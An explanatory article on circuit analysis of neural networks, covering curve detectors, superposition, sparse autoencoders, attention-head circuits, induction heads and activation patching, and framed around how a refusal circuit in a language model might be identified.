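# Circuit analysis of transformer language models, and what it shows about refusal

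## What a circuit is and how the research programme began

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. Researchers look for the internal parts that contribute to the behaviour, trace how those parts affect one another through their connections, and propose the resulting diagram as a description of the mechanism. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms a trained network runs. It began with networks that classify photographs and later moved to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude. Those assistants refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon. A circuit for refusal would show which parts of the model detect the harm and how that information leads to the words of a refusal.

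A small example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons (according to Distill, the online journal that published the early circuits work). A neuron here is a unit that multiplies each output from the previous layer's neurons by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in one of the network's later middle layers that fires for cars, and explains it through its inputs from earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Windows at the top of the image patch it covers excite the car neuron, as do wheels at the bottom.

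That is a stronger claim than "this neuron responds to cars" because it specifies the inputs and their layout. Anyone with access to the network can test it. A picture with the wheels above the windows should activate the neuron less than one with the wheels below them, and someone who edits the weights from the wheel detectors should be able to predict what changes.

### The three claims of 2020

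Olah and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, built their essay around three claims they called speculative. They took the format from Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which was badly wrong.

The researchers claimed that features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (sometimes a single neuron). The best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that fire for curved edges at a particular angle. When the researchers optimised an image to make such a neuron fire, the result showed curves. The photographs and synthetic images that made it fire also contained curves. When they rotated a picture, the neuron stopped firing and the one for the next angle started. They also looked at which earlier neurons fed the detector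 and which later neurons used it, and they set weights by hand that reproduced much of its behaviour. They conceded that something other than curves might, in rare cases, also make the neuron fire. Curves were also an easier case than whole objects, because many researchers at the time thought image networks responded mainly to texture and doubted that they represented whole objects at all.

A circuit is a subgraph made up of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weighted connections between them. The claim is that people can study and understand these subgraphs. Curve detectors were again the clearest example. The weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form a small grid, in which the positive weights trace out the curve. The weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same line. A more elaborate circuit recognises dog heads.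 It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that fire for both. The evidence for this circuit was weaker. Olah and his co-authors had inferred it from the weights and had not yet published a test in which they edited those weights. They also noted more direct routes that bypass the two pathways.

The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The authors described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image networks (AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet). These are simple visual features, and finding them in several networks does not establish that the networks share the same circuits. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell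 is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said more firmly that the same weights connect the same neurons from model to model, but he was still talking about vision.

In the same interview, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which makes a circuit a "partial program" that builds later features from earlier ones. He also said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

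### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a different layout from image classifiers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In the prompt "What is the color of grass?", the vector at the position of "grass" initially holds little more than the identity of that token.

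Each layer then adds to the vector in two ways. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so that a head working at the end of the prompt might bring over something about grass. Every head makes two separable decisions, where to look and what to copy, which researchers analyse as its QK and OV circuits. The MLP layer works at one position without looking at the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of a set of neurons, sets the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. In outline:

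stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has worked correctly, "green" has a high logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

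Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a component in layer 20 can directly read what a component in layer 3 wrote. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as linking features in adjacent layers only, but in a transformer an edge can skip layers. This multiplies the number of possible paths, and finding the important ones is a large part of the work.

Developers train such a model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model and found that reactions characteristic of the assistant, including safety concerns, appeared in the post-trained model's internal state while it was still processing the user's message.

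### Superposition and the move to learned features

In the layer after the clean car detector, InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and saw it as the likely source of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a problem for the whole approach because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections and nobody can read it as a single instruction.

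The geometry makes the arrangement possible. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks use this room. They made artificial inputs *x* with many features, forced them through a narrower layer, and trained the network to recover them:

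h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, b is a constant offset for each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the network had five features to store in two dimensions, and most features were active at once, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that each was usually absent, the network stored more of them.

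Two features stored in exactly opposite directions show why superposition can help. If only feature 1 is active, reading out feature 2 gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer. If both are active, they partly cancel and the network makes an error, but sparse features are seldom active together. A purely linear network cannot filter out the interference and never stores more features than it has dimensions. The toy networks show that superposition occurs in some settings, but Elhage and her co-authors thought it very unclear what carries over to real models.

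In language models the problem looked worse than in vision. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers first tried to train models without superposition by letting very few neurons fire at a time, but the neurons still responded to mixtures. To see why, suppose four equally common situations A, B, C and D each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for both.

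So the researchers left the neurons as they were and learned the features afterwards. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions *d*:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few features out of many. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came from a separate, similar effort.

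The typical learned feature was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron, and it could replace the neuron as the node of a circuit. However, the researchers looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder had found the right features and did not find a satisfactory one. They also took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The same doubt applies to any circuit built from learned features, which is also affected by whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

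### From Distill to the work of 2026

Distill published a series of invited short articles on InceptionV1 from March 2020 to April 2021, covering the model's early layers, its curve detectors and the symmetries in its weights. Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and joined colleagues in starting Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 2021, with Distill on hiatus, the new team launched its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, with a stated aim of reverse engineering transformer language models into programs that people can understand.

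The opening paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), studied tiny transformers. It could analyse a one-layer model with only attention heads without solving superposition, but this was not possible for a one-layer model that also had an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues later called that second model the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand", which is why the autoencoder work of 2023 began with a one-layer model. By May 2024 Anthropic was extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In March 2025 it published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which trace how active features affect one another on a single prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the team chose this single-prompt method mainly to avoid the stray weights that superposition creates between features,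 which make it harder to explain the model's behaviour across all prompts.

In 2026 the team worked largely on representations, or what a model's internal state contains at a given moment. The thread's feed, relayed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists six posts for the year up to early July. Three are long papers, on emotion concepts, putting activations into words, and a "global workspace".

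Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of feature strengths with ordinary prose. They train two copies of the language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals. To test the descriptions, the researchers took one from Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through a rhyming couplet, when the model seemed to be planning to end on "rabbit", and edited it to be about a mouse. They converted the edit into a vector and added it to the model's residual stream, and the rhyme changed about half the time. The descriptions are easy to read but not always true. For a text about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never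 mentions. The theme is usually right, though, and the researchers advise reading for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

In their July paper, Gurnee and colleagues study which words an internal state makes the model more likely to output. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer shifts the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. Applying the lens to an activation gives a ranked list of tokens. Many of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the part of the model's state that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

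### Circuits, probes and steering directions

These tools show what a state contains or what it tends to lead to. A description of a circuit has to show how the information got there and which later parts of the model use it. Two common kinds of result show neither, but can look like circuits.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property off a model's activations. If a probe at layer 12 can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the information is present at that layer, but the probe does not identify which heads or MLP layers put it there, and the model may never use it. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to or remove from the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not which components write it on ordinary prompts or which paths carry its effect.

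In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe asking a model for the colour of grass in one word. They found two features that were near duplicates by the usual descriptions. Both fired on the prompt, sat in similar middle layers, had similar top examples and directly promoted tokens related to green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The difference lay in the features downstream. The first fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. This suggested that the second feature would matter when the model was asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and steered against that feature, the model gave the code for blue instead.

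They also ran a small test of whether this works in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, and 0.381 when also given the downstream connections. The gain is modest, ten groups is a very small sample, and the researchers present the work as something to share at a lab meeting. Still, the grass example shows that a description of a direction can miss a lot when it leaves out the connections.

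The same gap applies to refusal. Researchers can find a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and they can make a model refuse or comply by adding or removing it. To identify a refusal circuit, they would also have to show which attention heads and MLP layers write that direction in response to a harmful request, and which later ones read it and raise the logits of words like "I can't".

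## How attention carries information between positions

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" only if something carries information from the first sentence to the last token. In a transformer, only attention heads carry information between positions, so every circuit that links an earlier word to a later output includes them. This applies to any circuit that links a harmful request to the first words of a refusal.

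Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to read what an attention head does from its weights. Their models had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. The paper also left out bias terms and normalisation, though researchers can fold most of these into the neighbouring weights.

### The residual stream as a sum

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the token's embedding (the vector the model first assigns to the token) plus the outputs of all earlier components. The heads in one layer work in parallel. A transformer is usually described as stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. You get exactly the same total if you split that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the outputs.

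Layers also read from the stream linearly. If an early layer writes through a weight matrix W_out and a later one reads through a weight matrix W_in, the product W_in W_out describes the direct connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. A single head reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore use separate subspaces and never affect each other. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component writes its negative, and the researchers saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

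Even so, many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. This is a major reason the researchers followed the weights between components instead of trying to interpret the stream directly.

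### The QK and OV circuits

A head has four matrices of its own. At every position, W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the stream vector *x* into a query, a key and a value. The head scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query at the destination *i* with the key at the source *j*. The softmax function turns those scores into attention weights A, which add up to 1 over the current position and all earlier ones. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and W_O maps it back into the stream:

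score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

A head's four weight matrices only ever appear in pairs, so they act as two matrices. W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from there. Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps that reduce the amount of computation. The destination affects how much a head copies from a source, but not what it copies, so if two positions attend to the same source with equal weight, the head adds the same vector from that source to both.

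### Path expansion in a one-layer model

A transformer with no layers only embeds a token and then unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where *t* is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. At best, such a model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

With one attention layer, the heads add their outputs before the unembedding:

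logits at i = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV W_E tⱼ)

Multiplying out the bracket gives a separate term for every route from an input token to the output. This is the path expansion:

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

The first term is the direct path. Like the model without layers, it can only adjust the logits according to the current token. Each head adds one more term, so a layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms in all. Inside a head's term, W_U W_OV W_E is the full OV circuit, a table that shows, for each token the head might attend to, how much doing so raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. The weights Aᵢⱼ come from the full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, a table of scores for every pair of destination and source tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

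Together, the two tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: a source token somewhere earlier, the current token, and the token whose logit changes. One head attended from "K" back to "Israel" and raised the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which makes an earlier token more likely to appear again wherever it would plausibly fit. By the researchers' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is based on the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that the table turns some combination of tokens into a positive multiple of itself, so those tokens raise one another's logits. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token that the head attends to.

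The tables also show why a head makes certain mistakes. Suppose one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and since its output depends only on the source, it raises "mind" and "bay" in both places. It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. They compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a very large linear regression, where the method is clear but there are too many numbers for anyone to keep in mind.

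### Composition of heads

In a model with two attention layers, the heads of the second layer read a stream that the first layer has already changed. A first-layer head can alter any of a later head's three inputs:

- In Q-composition, its output changes the later head's query, and so what the destination position matches. GPT-2 depends on this when it completes a sentence with the right name.
- In K-composition, its output changes the keys, and so which source positions match.
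- In V-composition, its output changes the values, and so what the later head copies.

V-composition is easy to include in the path expansion. If one head moves information from position 3 to 5 and another moves it from 5 to 9, the pair acts like a single "virtual attention head" that moves it from 3 to 9. The virtual head's OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. For two layers of 12 heads, the expansion has 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues tested whether the virtual heads mattered by recording every attention pattern, holding the patterns fixed, and removing all paths through more than one head. The model's loss (its prediction error) changed little.

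Q- and K-composition are different because they change the attention pattern in a way that no sum of simpler heads can reproduce. In the two-layer model that the researchers analyzed, K-composition with one first-layer head stood out. Their original diagram showed only this composition because a software bug had filtered out the rest. The corrected version shows that two second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

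### An induction head, step by step

The K-composition in that model produces induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If B followed A earlier and the current token is A again, an induction head raises the logit of B. It does this for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on stored knowledge of which tokens go together.

One attention layer cannot do this. The head has to attend to B because A came just before it, but in a one-layer model the key at B contains information only about B. A head in an earlier layer has to add the information about A to B's position first.

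In an informal July 2025 update from Anthropic, Olah described the two heads in terms of features, which the team could not extract in 2021. Every feature X has a related feature prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and another, say(X), which makes the model output X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the destination with prev(X) at the source, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X).

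In a made-up example, the input is the sequence A B C A, preceded by a special start token. In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position attends entirely to the position before it and writes the token there as a prev feature. B then carries prev(A), C carries prev(B), and the final A carries prev(C).

In the second layer, suppose the induction head's QK circuit gives a score of 6 when the source carries prev(X) for the current token X, a score of 2 to the start token, and 0 to everything else. For the final A, the only match is B, which carries prev(A). The exponentials of the five scores are about 7.4, 1, 403.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 413.8, and dividing each by that total gives the attention weights. Suppose also that the OV circuit writes 4 × say(X) when a source token X receives all the attention, and nothing for the start token.

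| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score from the final A | Attention weight | Written by the induction head at the final A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | nothing | 2 | 0.018 | nothing |
| 1 | A | prev(start) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 × say(A) |
| 2 | B | prev(A) | 6 | 0.975 | 3.90 × say(B) |
| 3 | C | prev(B) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 × say(C) |
| 4 | A | prev(C) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 × say(A) |

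If A, B and C were the only possible outputs and all other paths favoured them equally, the model would now give B a probability of about 96 per cent. Without the previous-token head, the score for B falls from 6 to 0. About 65 per cent of the attention then goes to the start token, and B and C each gain the same 0.35. The induction head no longer does induction, even though its weights have not changed. Its attention pattern alone does not show how much it depends on the earlier head.

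The start token's role in the example is realistic. When the current token has not appeared before, real induction heads attend to the first token, whose value vector is small, so they have almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for mostly positive eigenvalues, which both the matching and copying matrices should have if the account is right. The induction heads stood out from the other heads on both. Olah's update explains that this test makes sense because tokens behave like very simple features in the early layers, so a matrix that matches each X with its own prev(X), or turns it into its own say(X), has its large positive entries along the diagonal.

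Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested similar heads more directly by replacing their attention scores with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65 per cent, and a rule that also matched the last two tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. The textbook description therefore explains most of what an induction head does in a small model, but not all of its attention.

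Heads in other models can behave the same way on a repeated sequence but rely on a different circuit. GPT-2 stores position information in the residual stream, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a mechanism that uses it. An earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's query.

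### Where the expansion stops working

The path expansion treats the attention weights as given. If researchers record the weights on one prompt and hold them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens (apart from normalisation), and each path's contribution can be computed exactly. But the weights come from a softmax over products of queries and keys, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. When a head already attends strongly to one position, raising that position's score further barely changes its weight. In the example above, raising the score for B from 6 to 7 moves its weight only from 0.975 to 0.991. A method that estimates importance from small changes would therefore assign little importance to the earlier A, even though the head relies on it to find B. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and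 colleagues, 2025) breaks attention patterns down into interactions between features to explain why a head attends where it does.

MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, are harder to analyze than attention layers. Their activation function is non-linear, so the output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of the outputs for each. The expansion therefore cannot continue through an MLP layer. It still works up to the first MLP layer, where it shows which tokens increase or decrease a neuron's activation, and from the last MLP layer to the logits. Researchers have to work out what the neurons in between represent, and superposition makes that difficult.

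The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip the layer, which gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, before counting the MLP layers. Most of them presumably contribute very little, but we can't tell from the expansion alone which ones matter. Normalisation also rescales the stream at every layer by an amount that depends on the input, so the sizes of paths through different layers are hard to compare.

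### The abrupt appearance of induction heads in training

These limits kept Olsson and colleagues from working out the mechanism from a large model's weights, so they gathered indirect evidence for their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions from what is already in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of that following token.

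"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines snapshots saved during the training of 34 models, from attention-only models with one layer to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at position 500 than at position 50. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer models showed none of these changes.

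The individual predictions changed in line with the hypothesis. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Two things that appear together need not cause each other, so the researchers changed the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number *s* between 0 and 1 that mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

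new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

This change supplies the information that the previous-token head normally provides, so a single layer can do induction. With it, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they had without the change. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from the small models and found that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads in models without MLP layers.

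The evidence for the largest models consists of examples rather than complete ablations or a reading of the weights. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word across English, French and German. Another head was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads match on meaning as well as on exact tokens, which makes a broad role for them plausible but gives little indication of how much of the models' in-context learning they account for.

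Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. For the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, the grades were:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
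| Removing the heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | none | none | plausibility only |
| The mechanism in the weights | weak | none | none |
| Extrapolation from small models | not applicable | not applicable | analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads contribute at least some of a model's in-context learning as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and as medium in large models.

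The main alternative explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that the abrupt change marks the point where a model first learns to compose heads. Induction heads would then appear together with other composed heads, which might contribute more to in-context learning in a large model. The timing of the change was also measured less precisely in the large models, which had about 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

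Oddly, every model scored about 0.4 on this measure after the abrupt change, whether it had two layers or forty. Large models do predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so comparing tokens 50 and 500 doesn't capture that gain.

### Other heads and few-shot learning

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new case. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that affect this ability in GPT-J, an open language model. These heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task. If researchers add this vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model can still perform the task.

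On few-shot prompts, the heads with the largest effect attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. Some also passed the test for induction on random repeated tokens, but others with fairly large effects did not, so it was unclear which of the two properties mattered.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score. To measure the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer showed the rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task and measured how much the probability of the correct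 answer rose.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads by either score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage simply because some of them also carried function vectors.

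To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads that scored high as one kind while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They removed a head by replacing its output with an average. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

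On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the result was reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two papers measured different abilities, so they disagree less than their main findings suggest. In the smallest models, however, removing either kind of head affected Olsson and colleagues' measure no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects they saw in models of similar size.

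The comparison also favours function-vector heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads only for where they attend on random text. They used separate tasks to choose heads and to test them, which rules out the simplest form of circularity, but a head chosen for its effect on one few-shot task is still more likely to matter for another. The result is good evidence that few-shot learning in larger models does not rely mainly on copying repeated sequences, though it does not show how function-vector heads extract the rule from the examples.

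Induction may still matter for how models acquire the ability. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the more effective function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This is compatible with the earlier work of Olsson and colleagues, who considered their case more solid for when induction heads form than for the end of training.

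## Finding the parts behind a behaviour by intervention

A model's weights alone do not show which of its many paths a behaviour depends on, so researchers intervene by running the model, overwriting the output of one component partway through, and checking whether the behaviour changes. When they do this by hand, they follow a fairly fixed order. They choose a behaviour, build pairs of prompts, and pick a measure of the output. Then they find the components that affect the output directly and trace what those components depend on.

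The best-known result of this procedure is a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

### The behaviour, the prompts and the measure

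Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. The task has an obvious algorithm, which gave the researchers a hypothesis to check: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

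The next step is to choose a contrast pair, two matched prompts that differ only in the property under study. The clean prompt produces the behaviour and the corrupted one does not. The choice of pair limits what an experiment can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in". Corrupting it to "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while translating it into Italian picks out components that track the language. Neither pair will reveal the components that lead the model to predict a place name, because a place name should come next in both prompts.

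Some earlier studies corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in similar tokens and found that the two methods identified different components. In their search for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with token swaps. On the Mary and John task, noise disrupted an early head that normally links the two occurrences of "John", and that head then scored as harmful on two of their three measures. They recommend token swaps, which keep the inputs similar to those the model normally processes.

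Most researchers measure the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages about 3.5 on this task, which means it gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". A component that raises both logits equally does not change the difference, so the measure excludes components that only make names in general more likely. Logits also suit the model because its components contribute to them by addition. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

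### Direct logit attribution

Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit difference splits into shares, one for each component. Write *u* for a token's row in the unembedding matrix and σ for the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Leaving aside constant terms, the share of a component that wrote the vector *c* is:

share of c = (u_Mary − u_John) · c / σ

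In a made-up two-dimensional example, u_Mary − u_John is (2, −1), a head writes (3, 1), and σ is 2. The head's share, the amount it adds to the logit difference, is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. One run of the model gives every component's share.

Direct logit attribution holds σ fixed, although σ would change if the component were absent. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 small on ordinary text. On average, the estimates missed the true direct effect on the correct token's logit by about half its size. They matched it exactly in a version of the model retrained to work without the normalisation step. An error of that size need not change which components stand out. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeats its attributions with a method that avoids the approximation, and this changed the magnitudes but not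 the conclusions. It seems safer to use direct logit attribution to rank components than to measure their effects.

The bigger limitation is that the method measures only a component's direct contribution to the output. A head whose output another head uses to identify the right name can have a share near zero and still be essential.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching also picks up these indirect effects. It takes three runs:

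1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

The patching effect is the part of the lost logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

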